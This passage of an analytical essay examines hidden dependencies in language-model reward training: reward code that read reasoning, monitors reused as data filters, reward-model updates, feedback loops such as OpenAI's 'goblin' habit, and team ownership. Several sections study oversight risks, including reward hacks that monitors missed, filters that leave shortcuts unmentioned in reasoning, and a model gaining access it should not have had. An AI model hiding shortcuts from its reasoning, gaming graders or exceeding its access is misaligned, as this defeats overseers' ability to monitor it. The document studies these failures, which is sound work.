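The covariance formula from the discussion of entanglement helps explain why Google's and OpenAI's results differ. A reward changes how often a model mentions something only to the extent that its score varies with those mentions. In Google's run, the decline in mentions suggests that rollouts that openly discussed shortcuts tended to lose reward. OpenAI's grader had access to the reasoning, but its scores seem to have depended little on it. A component that only checks whether a file is in the right folder would give the same score regardless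 of the reasoning, even if the code passed it the entire transcript.

Anthropic's figure of 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error put direct pressure on the reasoning. The true share depends on how many of the components exposed to the reasoning gave different scores because of it. A reward model is more likely to have done this than a simple check of the result.

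The damage ran in the opposite direction from what the 2015 paper describes. An ad-click model makes the same predictions however many undeclared consumers read them, and problems start when its owners change it. The reward code that read the reasoning was part of the training process, so it could change that reasoning. This harmed the reasoning's other users, the researchers who relied on it to monitor the model.

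Access restrictions also protect the reasoning less completely than they would protect a log file. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that even when nothing scores the written reasoning, reinforcement learning shapes it indirectly, through its contribution to highly rewarded answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that these indirect effects matter more than the accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so rewards on the output probably affect the reasoning too.

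### Monitoring tools that also select training data

A component that reads only what it should can still cause problems if its scores are used in ways its owner didn't plan for. A team might use a reward model's scores to filter data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), choose the best of several answers, judge a finished model or train another reward model. Rollouts can also have unplanned uses, such as when a company reuses the highly rewarded ones as fine-tuning data.

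Anthropic's April 2026 report documents a closely related case, in which the tools that monitor reinforcement learning for suspicious behaviour also filter SFT data. The filter influences what a model learns because it determines which examples the model imitates, even though the monitors aren't reward components and Anthropic doesn't train directly against them.

Any weakness in the reused tools affects both stages. In Anthropic's tests on a set of realistic reward hacks, a key component of the monitoring reliably caught about 90% of them. The ones it missed included doing only the part of a task that earns a grade, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. If a second, unrelated tool also missed one kind of hack in ten, the two together would miss about one in a hundred. Using the same tool twice still misses one in ten, because the filter will tend to miss the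 same kinds of hack that the monitor missed during reinforcement learning.

Some of Anthropic's SFT data came from transcripts of previous models, and some of the filters on that data had access to the written reasoning. Anthropic lists this, along with the 8% error, as an exception to its rule against training on monitors of the reasoning. Such a filter can remove most shortcuts and still increase the proportion that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the transcripts contain 100 shortcuts, 80 of them mentioned in the reasoning. If the filter removes 90% of the mentioned shortcuts and 30% of the others, 8 mentioned and 14 unmentioned shortcuts remain. The total falls by 78%, but the unmentioned share rises from 20% to 64%.

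The filtered data can keep influencing new models after the practice that shaped it has stopped. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning, and that this is the main indirect incentive of its kind it is aware of.

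OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood Research warns in its review that this could spread hard-to-monitor reasoning. Redwood thinks this spread and the indirect effects of rewarding outputs may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### What a new reward model does to each user

The effect of an update depends on how each consumer uses the scores. Teams commonly train reward models on pairs of answers, using the formula

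P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the score. The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score fits the preferences equally well. A retrained reward model can therefore agree perfectly with the old one about which answers are better, and by how much, while scoring everything half a point lower.

The table compares such an update with one that changes the model's judgment by removing its bias towards long answers, as in the length penalty example.

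| Consumer | What it uses | All scores fall by 0.5 | Length bias disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with group averages | Differences between rollouts | No change | Long answers lose an unfair advantage |
| Filter for SFT data | Scores above a fixed threshold | Accepts fewer answers | Accepts fewer long answers |
| Choice among several answers | The highest score | No change | Chooses long answers less often |
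| Evaluation judge | The average score | Every model looks worse | Long-winded models look worse |
| Reward model already trained on the old scores | A stored copy of the old judgments | No change | Keeps the length bias |

The reward model's owner would probably test an update on reinforcement learning, the model's intended use. If the update lowered every score by 0.5, it would pass, because the training program subtracts the group's average from each score and the drop cancels out. But the SFT filter could lose more than half its data. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 accepts 15.9% of answers before the update and 6.7% after it. The people who run the filter might conclude that the model generating the answers had got worse.

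A uniform drop in scores doesn't change which answer a team chooses, and removing the length bias usually improves the choice. Suppose a concise answer of 200 words has a true quality of 1.0 and a padded one of 600 words has a true quality of 0.5. With a bias of 0.5 points per 100 words, the padded answer scores 3.5 and the concise one 2.0, so the team picks the padded answer. After the update removes the bias, the scores are 0.5 and 1.0, and the team picks the concise one. But if the team had been subtracting its own length penalty without the knowledge of the reward model's owner, the update would leave it with the stale correction described earlier.

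If an evaluation team uses the reward model as a judge, correcting the reward model's bias can make an unchanged language model appear to get worse. Suppose the language model's answers average 400 words and have a true quality of 1.5. The biased reward model gives them an average score of 3.5 and the corrected one gives them 1.5, so anyone comparing results from before and after the update would see a steep decline. Rescoring the old answers with the corrected reward model would solve this, but only if the evaluation team knew about the update.

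If a reward model is used both to train a policy and to judge it, its biases can make the policy look better than it is, even if the reward model is never updated. A policy could learn to gain a full point by adding 200 words of padding to every answer, and the evaluation would then show a full point of improvement. Once OpenAI used its sycophancy evaluation scores to train GPT-5, it needed other evidence, such as tests on live traffic, to check whether the training had worked. Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by keeping its monitors and alignment audits out of training, although their findings still influence the changes it makes.

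Reward models trained on the scores of other reward models can be the hardest to fix. Suppose a team trains a small reward model to imitate the biased one. The owners of the original later remove the bias and announce that length penalties are no longer necessary. The copy still has the bias, so if the second team drops its length penalty, its policy will gain 0.5 points per 100 words of padding. The announcement was correct only for the original, and the owners had no way of knowing that a copy existed.

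### Known and unknown users

These uses of a reward model closely match the 2015 mechanism, because scores pass from a producer to a consumer, the two can have different owners, and an improvement for one can harm the other. In the documented case at Anthropic, however, the consumer is declared, because the company knows that the filter uses the monitoring tools and has published the fact. The case supports the claim that outputs acquire several uses inside AI companies, but not the claim that their producers are unaware of those uses.

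Companies can report only the undeclared links they have found, so published cases will always understate how common such links are. The errors in reward code suggest that these links can last a long time. Anthropic's error affected three models, and OpenAI found its error only after building a tool to look for it. Checking the data that reached each component could have exposed either error sooner.

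Users of public reward models come closest to the original definition of undeclared consumers. Anyone can download such a model, as Lamparth and colleagues did for their experiments on length penalties, and the publisher has no list of everyone who trains on it. In the prediction systems of 2015, an unannounced correction could break an undeclared consumer. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so its users avoid that problem, but they may keep training on a flaw that the publisher has already fixed.

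## Feedback loops, direct and hidden

An unplanned use of a model's output can affect how the model is later trained. If one team logs a model's answers and another team later picks training examples from the log, those answers become training data for the model's successor. Sculley and colleagues warn that undeclared consumers can create such feedback loops, and they distinguish direct loops from hidden ones.

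In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. An ad-click predictor, for example, determines which ads people see, so its later training data covers only the ads it selected. Sculley and colleagues say the theoretically correct solution is to use bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options, but note that these may not scale to the number of options in a real system. They suggest adding some randomness to the selection or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence.

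In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Suppose one system selects the products on a web page and another selects related reviews. When the product selector improves, people click differently on the reviews. The review selector adapts to those clicks, which can change what people do with the products. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model may change how another firm's model bids and buys.

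Feedback loops make it hard to predict what a model will do before its release, a problem Sculley and colleagues call "analysis debt". They say that both direct and hidden loops are harder to detect and fix when they work gradually, as they may when a company updates its models infrequently. A company that releases a language model every few months may need several releases to notice a trend.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

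OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trend of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score or training metric changed sharply. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few creature mentions asked to include them in the check. It showed that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

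With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase. The creatures were especially common in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

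The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other rollouts on the same tasks. The reward component designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is a share of datasets, not answers, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. A reward equally likely to score either group higher would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so even an audit that small would be fairly good evidence.

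This reward applied only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions of the creatures rose in those rollouts, they rose by nearly the same proportion in rollouts without the prompt. A habit can spread to other prompts within a single training run, without a feedback loop, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

The loop arises when the company reuses the answers. OpenAI describes it in five steps:

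1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts.
4. The company uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

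OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The mentions were so concentrated in that personality that retiring it could have removed about two thirds of them without changing the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that banned the creatures by name, along with other animals, unless one was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

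The evidence is stronger for the first steps of the loop than for the last. The audit links the reward to the creatures, and the search found the creatures in the SFT data, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much that data contributed. GPT-5.5's increase could have come from the data, or from the reward if it was still part of that model's training. OpenAI could distinguish these causes by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one with the creature examples and one without, and comparing them before any reinforcement learning.

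By the 2015 definitions, this is mostly a direct feedback loop, because the models' answers became training data for the same line of models. The reuse of rollouts contributed to the loop and may or may not have been undeclared. OpenAI does not say whether the people who designed the Nerdy reward knew that rollouts from its training could end up in SFT data.

The case is much weaker evidence that people fail to foresee what several rewards favour together. The audit attributed the fault to one component. Its owner could have found the fault by comparing the component's scores for answers with and without creatures, if somebody had thought of creatures. Those scores would not have shown how far the habit would spread to other prompts and later models.

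### How a rare habit grows

A result by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, makes it possible to estimate how fast such a habit can grow. They consider a model that produces K candidate answers, from which a person picks one. The probability of picking an answer is proportional to e^r, where r is the value that the person places on it. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large and the new model fits its data perfectly, then

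p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

The average is the same for every answer, so each generation multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e raised to the difference in their values. A habit that adds 1.1 to an answer's value triples the odds, because e^1.1 ≈ 3.

Suppose that 0.1% of answers contain the habit at the start.

| Generation | Share of answers with the habit | Increase in percentage points |
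|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 19.6% | 12.1 |
| 6 | 42.2% | 22.6 |

The pressure is the same in every generation, but the first increase is tiny and the sixth is over a hundred times larger. A team would need about 7,900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, but only about 300 for the fourth. A company with millions of users has plenty of answers, so its main difficulty is knowing which of thousands of possible habits to count.

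Tripling is an invented rate, but it is close to the rise OpenAI published for "goblin", which became 2.75 times as common after GPT-5.1 launched, while "gremlin" became 1.52 times as common. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for the later models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the growth continued at that rate.

The formula has the same shape as the ideal policy under a drift penalty. Ferbach and colleagues show that retraining for t generations on picks from very many candidates has the same effect as training the original model once on the reward with β = 1/t. Four generations match a single run with β = 0.25, and forty match a run with β = 0.025, which barely restrains the policy. A drift penalty inside each generation doesn't prevent this accumulation if the company measures drift from the latest model, because each new starting point already includes the habit learned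 so far.

The reward can favour the habit without being designed to. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures that a separate classifier could identify with confidence. The reward did not specify any of the ten classes, such as planes and cats, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so their proportions became more and more uneven. The Nerdy reward seems to have worked in a similar way, favouring creatures because they correlate with playfulness.

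### What stops the growth

Removing the faulty reward stops the odds from rising but doesn't bring them back down. If 7.5% of a model's answers have the habit and the next model learns by imitating an unselected sample of them, about 7.5% of the next model's answers will have it too. OpenAI was therefore right to filter the data as well as remove the reward. But a filter that looks for words works only for habits that somebody has already identified, and the list of creatures kept growing during the investigation.

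Fresh data can limit the spread of habits that nobody has identified. Suppose that a share η of each generation's training data is selected answers from the previous model, and the rest comes from a source in which the habit stays at 0.1%. While the habit is rare, selection triples it in the recycled share, so each generation multiplies it by about 3η and adds a little from the fresh data. If η is below one third, 3η is less than 1 and the habit stops growing. If η is above one third, the habit spreads until it appears in roughly (3η − 1)/2 of all answers.

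| Recycled share of the data | Habit after four generations | Habit in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The middle row is the most worrying in practice, because after four generations the habit appears in fewer than 1% of answers, and a team could easily conclude that making half the data fresh had solved the problem.

The number of candidates also limits the effect of selection, because a person who picks one answer out of K can make any type of answer at most K times as common. With four candidates, the preference that tripled the odds of a rare habit would only about double its frequency. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the recycled share of the data is below 1/K (a quarter for four candidates), the model's drift from the fresh data stays within a fixed limit, whatever people prefer. Picks of this kind already reach other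 people's training data. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge.

In the experiment with the confident classifier, making two thirds of the training images real kept the ten classes roughly even. The average reward still rose before levelling off, so the fresh data did not stop the generator from learning what the selection favoured. The guarantee also assumes that the fresh data are free of the habit. As models' output makes up more of the web, the new text a company collects may already contain it.

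### Ratings from users whose tastes change

Users' ratings create a similar loop, since users can rate only the answers that a model gives them. The thumbs-up reward in the withdrawn GPT-4o update was one example. The calculations above assume that people's preferences stay the same from one generation to the next, but in practice they may move towards what people see every day.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this movement to the theory. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users' preferences by a vector w with one number for each feature. An answer's value is the inner product of the two lists, so it is high when the answer has the features that users currently like. After each round of retraining, the preferences shift towards the model's average output:

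w_next = (1 − β)w + β · (average features of the new model's answers)

Here β is the speed at which tastes adapt and has nothing to do with the drift penalty.

When all the training data is recycled, the system can end up with the model producing only one type of answer and users liking that type best. This can happen with any type that has a large enough advantage at the start. In an experiment on the same ten classes of images, simulated users who initially preferred planes raised the share of planes from about 10% to over 95% within 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats moved the model towards cats.

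The images would probably have collapsed into one class even with fixed tastes, as they did when Ferbach and colleagues selected for planes. Wei and colleagues found that the speed of adaptation mainly changed how fast preferences drifted. The change in tastes matters more for measurement, because at every end point users' preferences match the model's output exactly, so the output has the highest possible value to them. A model that draws only planes and one that draws only cats would both get a perfect score in a satisfaction survey. To learn how the model has changed its users' tastes, a company needs a record of those tastes from before the loop began, or ratings from people who don't use the model.

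Wei and colleagues also prove that enough fresh data leads to a single outcome, whatever the starting preferences. With the settings of their experiment, the proof's condition would allow only about one part in ten billion of the data to be recycled. But in the experiment, all ten classes stayed roughly even from both starting points with 10% of the data recycled. They describe the condition as a worst case, so the experiment is the better guide, although its users were simulated and the main results come from single runs.

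The composition of the fresh data can matter as much as its quantity. In one experiment, simulated users preferred planes, and the aim was to keep each of four classes, including frogs and ships, at 8% or more of the output. When fresh data made up half the total and was spread evenly across the classes, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When it made up only a third but was weighted towards the classes at risk, all four stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, and the assumed collection cost was about 7% higher. With an even spread, meeting the target took 80% fresh data and cost about 50% more than the weighted design. However, the weighted design works only if someone knows in advance which classes need protecting.

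### Reward models that retrain on the policy's answers

Companies often retrain a reward model on new answers from the policy, so that people can correct the scores the policy has learned to exploit. This creates a loop between the two models, because the policy's answers shape what the reward model learns, and its scores then shape how the policy changes.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop by asking what a policy would maximise if its training took the next reward model into account. They show that it would maximise the current score plus a second term, which measures how adding an answer to the reward model's training data would change the scores that the policy earns overall. If the reward model learns by minimising squared errors, the sum for an answer y becomes

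r(y) − c(y) · (r(y) − U(y))

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, and c measures how strongly training on that answer would shift the scores. When c is positive, the second term discounts any answer that the reward model overrates, because people would label it correctly and retraining would then lower its score.

In the earlier example with the biased reward model, a padded answer scored 3.5 but had a true quality of 0.5, and a concise answer scored 2.0 with a true quality of 1.0. The scores therefore exceeded true quality by 3.0 and 1.0. If c is 0.8 for both, the padded answer is worth 3.5 − 0.8 × 3.0 = 1.1 and the concise one is worth 2.0 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2, so the concise answer ranks higher. Standard training leaves out the subtracted term and favours the padded answer.

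Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out this term can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. More data can make the reward model worse even when the labels are correct. In their tests on small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value of answers. Such a model can't be accurate for every answer, and the policy's output determines which answers it is trained on. Adding an approximation of the missing term to the policy's training prevented the collapse in small simulations and with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

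The missing term corrects only the gap between the reward model and the people who label its data. If those people rate flattery highly, a reward model that does the same is accurate by this standard, and every round of retraining will confirm its scores. Retraining can therefore fix a reward model that misjudges what users like, but it can't change the users' preference for flattery.

### Two companies' models

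The hidden loop between two trading firms also has a counterpart in language models, since companies train on text from the web, some of it generated by other companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output. They borrow their assumptions from research on performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later train on.

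That research centers on stable points, where a model is already the best fit to the data it has brought about, so retraining doesn't change it. Suppose the average length of the answers in a model's next training set is 100 words plus a fraction s of the current model's average length. With s = 0.5, repeated retraining leads to 200 words, because 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200. With s = 0.9 it leads to 1,000 words, and with s = 1 the answers keep getting longer without limit. For s below 1, the loop multiplies the 100 words by 1/(1 − s). A stable length is therefore not evidence of a good length, and a team that retrained until the length stopped changing could end up with answers ten times as long as the fresh data alone would have produced.

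Zhang and colleagues prove that two interacting models also converge on a stable point if changes in the models affect their data weakly enough, which a large share of real data can ensure. They then examine what happens at that point when people select more of one model's training data. Earlier theory found that such selection always helps a single model that learns only from itself, but with two models it can have the opposite effect.

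Suppose a company selects its captioning model's best captions. Selection raises accuracy by 1 point but also makes captions ten words longer, and every ten extra words lower accuracy by half a point, so in isolation the model gains half a point. Now suppose another company's model trains on these captions, the first model trains on that model's output, and 80% of any extra length comes back in each round. The extra length builds up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 words, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. The first model ends up 1.5 points less accurate than it would have been without selection, and its owners would have no reason to look for the cause in another company's model.

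Zhang and colleagues give a worked example of such a reversal between a captioning model and an image model. With the numbers they chose, however, each retraining overshoots by more than the last, so the two models would move away from the stable point where the reversal occurs. Their simulation of two simple statistical models is better evidence. Selecting more of the first model's data improved both models when they influenced each other weakly, but improved the first and harmed the second when the influence was strong.

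No published incident is comparable, perhaps because nobody can observe both halves of such a loop. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the word "debt", part of the 2015 vocabulary, because it implies that a team could return to having none. That doesn't seem possible for loops through users and the web, since a company can't stop its models from influencing the world without withdrawing them.

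### Loops through developers

A company's own staff can also create a hidden feedback loop. Suppose an evaluation reveals a fault in a model, and the developers change the training and run the evaluation again. Anthropic points out that frequently repeating this cycle can make a model do well on the evaluation in a narrow way, much as training on the evaluation itself would. The risk is greater when the developers can choose from many changes, because they tend to keep the ones that happen to raise the score.

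Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no real effect, and the evaluation's random error has a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will appear to improve the model by about 1.9 points on average. If the team repeats this every week, the model will seem to improve steadily even though it isn't getting better. Searching the training set for evaluation data wouldn't reveal the problem, because none has entered it.

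Anthropic faced this risk when early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview revealed behaviour such as gaining access the model shouldn't have had. The company added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, and developed them without repeatedly checking the results against any evaluation. It also didn't reward the model for completing the work in these tasks. Such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave less visibly.

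### Habits inherited through transcripts

A loop can pass on the effects of a pressure that a company has removed. This may have happened with Mythos Preview, because the chain of transcripts behind it leads back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic has published no estimate of the effect.

How long such an influence lasts depends on what later generations add. If each model only imitates its predecessor's reasoning, the habit persists at full strength. If half of each model's way of reasoning comes from the transcripts and the rest from sources without the habit, one sixteenth of the original effect remains after four generations. New pressure of the same kind would renew the habit, and the later error that exposed reasoning to reward code may have done so.

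Filters on the transcripts can also add pressure toward unmentioned shortcuts. In the earlier example, a filter with access to the reasoning cut mentioned shortcuts from 80 to 8 and unmentioned ones from 20 to 14. If the next model took shortcuts in those proportions and its transcripts went through the same filter, about 1 mentioned and 10 unmentioned shortcuts would remain out of every 22, and the unmentioned share would rise from 64% to 92%. Each pass multiplies the odds that a remaining shortcut is unmentioned by seven, just as each generation tripled the odds of the habit in the growth calculation.

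The filter still does some good, because even the unmentioned shortcuts fall from 20 to 14 to 10. But people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would see mentioned shortcuts fall from 80 to 8 to 1 and would greatly overestimate the improvement. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic applied such filters to only some of its data and does not say whether it did so in several generations. It would also be much harder to notice than the goblins, which anyone who used ChatGPT could see, because users would have nothing to complain about when the reasoning omits a shortcut.

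## Whether divided ownership is the cause

Stale corrections, undeclared uses and feedback loops seem more likely to go unnoticed when nobody is responsible for the whole system. In the length-penalty example, one team removed a bias that another team's penalty existed to cancel, and both teams' checks looked fine. Divided ownership is therefore a natural explanation for why people fail to foresee what a set of rewards favours together, but there are other possible reasons, and some apply just as well to one person working alone.

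### Scattered, incalculable or unmeasured

Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.15 points for each search. It answers correctly 45% of the time if it searches four times and 25% of the time if it searches once. The person responsible for correctness knows that the three extra searches gain 0.20 points on average, and the person responsible for the search penalty knows that they lose 0.45 points. Training therefore favours the single search by 0.25 points. Neither person can tell this from their own component, but the two could predict it by talking to each other.

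Other results can't be calculated in advance, however much anyone knows, and only appear when the training is run. The agent might learn to pack three questions into one search, or to give vague answers that the grader accepts. Anyone can use the formula for the ideal policy to compare two written answers, but it doesn't show which answers are worth comparing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Which of them turn up in training also depends on how often the policy produces them at the start, as Clay and colleagues found with their film quotation.

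Sometimes the result is easy to see but nobody looks. Anyone can count a trained agent's searches without knowing how the reward works. But a team that tracks only the total reward will see it rise and may never notice that the agent has almost stopped searching.

These cases differ in what would have prevented the surprise: a conversation between the owners, a trial training run, or a check on the finished model. Divided ownership directly explains only the surprises that a conversation would have prevented. It can contribute to the others, for example if every team assumes that a check is another team's job.

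### Why people divide the work

Programmers divide a system among several people so that each person needs to know less. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Separate groups should be able to write modules with little communication, and to change one drastically without changing the others. Parnas argued that this works only if the designer chooses the right boundaries between modules.

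The paper's example is a program that takes lines of text, rotates each one so that every word comes first in turn, and lists the results alphabetically. One way to divide it is to make each processing step a module. Every module then depends on how the program stores lines in memory, so changing the storage means changing them all. The other way is to have one module store the lines and the rest call it to get characters. A change to the storage then affects only that module. The two designs could produce identical programs once assembled, so they differ only in what the programmer of each module needs to know. Parnas called the principle behind the second design information hiding, because each module hides a design decision from the others.

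A reward component can hide how it calculates a score, but not which answers score highly, because the policy learns which answers those are. The owner of a readability formula can make it run faster without telling anyone, as long as the scores stay the same. But changing which sentences count as readable changes the policy, and may also change the effect of every other component. By Parnas's standard, assigning each component to a different person is the wrong way to divide the work, because the decision each owner is most likely to revise affects everyone else.

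### Conway's law and the studies that test it

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim now known as Conway's law. He reasoned that the groups designing two parts of a system must agree on an interface if the parts communicate, and have nothing to negotiate if they don't. In one of his examples, a research firm assigned five people to a compiler for the language COBOL and three to one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

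Reward components don't fit this argument. They never call one another, so their owners have no interface to negotiate, but each component affects the others' results by changing the policy. The organisation's structure can therefore appear to match the code well without reflecting the most important dependencies.

Conway also observed that an organisation can't effectively pursue a design when the people who would have to agree on it can't communicate. A reward that is a weighted sum requires very little agreement, because each owner can add a term without consulting anyone. Verma's gate, which multiplies four corrections by a measure of correctness, would require several owners to accept that someone else's component controls theirs. If Conway was right, teams that rarely talk to each other will tend to build rewards as sums.

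In companies, the ties between people often match the technical dependencies in their work. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of this pattern. Of the studies that described industries and firms, 70% strongly supported it, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. But 56% of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let these groups coordinate in new ways. AI companies are hierarchical like other firms but can use the same tools, so it isn't obvious which set of studies applies better to them.

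These studies mostly test whether the two structures match, rather than whether divided teams cause faults. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2008), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, come a little closer to testing the second. They measured how far a design change in one component could spread to others and found that this varied by up to a factor of eight between products, which they link to how the developers were organised. Colfer and Baldwin also describe a "mirroring trap", in which a firm organised around its current design falls behind when a new design cuts across its internal boundaries. For fast-changing industries, they recommend that people know about more of the system than they are responsible for.

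The most direct evidence about faults comes from Windows Vista, an operating system with more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili devised eight measures of how an organisation had worked on each component, including the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those who had since left the company, and the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. These measures identified failure-prone components significantly better than measures of the code itself, such as complexity, dependencies and test coverage.

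This result supports the idea that scattered responsibility and faults are correlated, but predicting faults doesn't establish what causes them. A difficult component may attract more engineers and also fail more often. The result also comes from ordinary software, whose components have interfaces. Rewards lack that protection, so the effect could be larger for them, but the Vista data can't be used to estimate how large.

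### Field studies of machine learning teams

For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 people who build machine learning systems at Microsoft, mostly in senior roles, and collected 551 survey responses. They concluded that when a system has several models, each model's results affect how the others train, even if their code is separate. Separate teams would therefore have to collaborate closely to train or maintain the full system. Improving one part can also make the whole system worse, because the other parts are not tuned to the improvement.

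This matches what Sculley and colleagues described at Google, but the support is only partly independent because the Microsoft researchers cited the 2015 paper. They also present the point as a synthesis of their data and discussions with experts, and don't report how many teams had experienced it.

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, only six of which were big technology companies. Disagreements about training data were the most common complaint. In most of the organisations, one team built the model and a different team collected and understood the data. Some data sources changed without warning, and most organisations had no system to detect this. One participant worked with data rows of up to 10,000 features, and other people kept adding more. "I just cannot track 10,000 features,"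 the participant said.

These accounts fit the idea of scattered knowledge well. Eight participants said they had to understand the whole product to work out what their model should do, even though the work was divided. But the same interviews also support other explanations. Model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and only two participants reported any requirement about fairness. A team with no requirement for a behaviour has little reason to measure it. Nineteen participants also said that the uncertainty of machine learning itself made it hard to estimate how long a project would take.

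The study has no comparison group of projects run by one person, so it can't show how many of the problems came from dividing the work. Putting everyone on one team doesn't always solve them. In one organisation, a team of eight built an entire health product, and its only data scientist still felt somewhat isolated.

### Who owns the rewards at AI companies

None of these studies covers reward-based training of language models, and AI companies publish very little about who owns which reward component. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes separately tested changes, but not which teams made them or who set the weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Model Behavior as the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, but responsibility for the model's behavior doesn't show who owned the rewards. Verma's book is a rare first-hand account with clear ownership of every component, because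 Verma owned them all.

Redwood Research, guessing from outside the company, speculates that Anthropic's reward-code error arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for ensuring that all the tasks avoided the mistake.

Divided ownership is a plausible cause. If 20 groups each have a separate 5% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 64%. But the chance would be the same if one person built 20 tasks with a separate 5% risk for each. Anthropic also described a single technical error that affected three kinds of task, which points to a fault in shared code at least as much as to separate mistakes by several groups. The more important point in Redwood's account is that nobody was checking every task.

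Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the error, as long as the inspector knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. With 8% of episodes affected, a sample of 100 would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries. Redwood thinks a few hours of work should have been enough to notice it in the two earlier models, in time to protect Claude Mythos Preview. But a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including the earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

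Redwood's diagnosis also concerns a simpler failure than entanglement would cause. Anthropic had a rule that applied to every task, and one person with access to all the tasks could have checked compliance without having to predict how several rewards would interact.

### Other explanations

Four other explanations could account for the published cases:

- **Unpredictable training:** nobody could have worked out the result without running the training.
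- **A missing check:** the fault was present in the system, and a test that people could reasonably have thought of would have found it.
- **A spreading habit:** the model carried something it had learned in one context over to others.
- **An overruled warning:** somebody noticed the fault, and the people in charge went ahead anyway.

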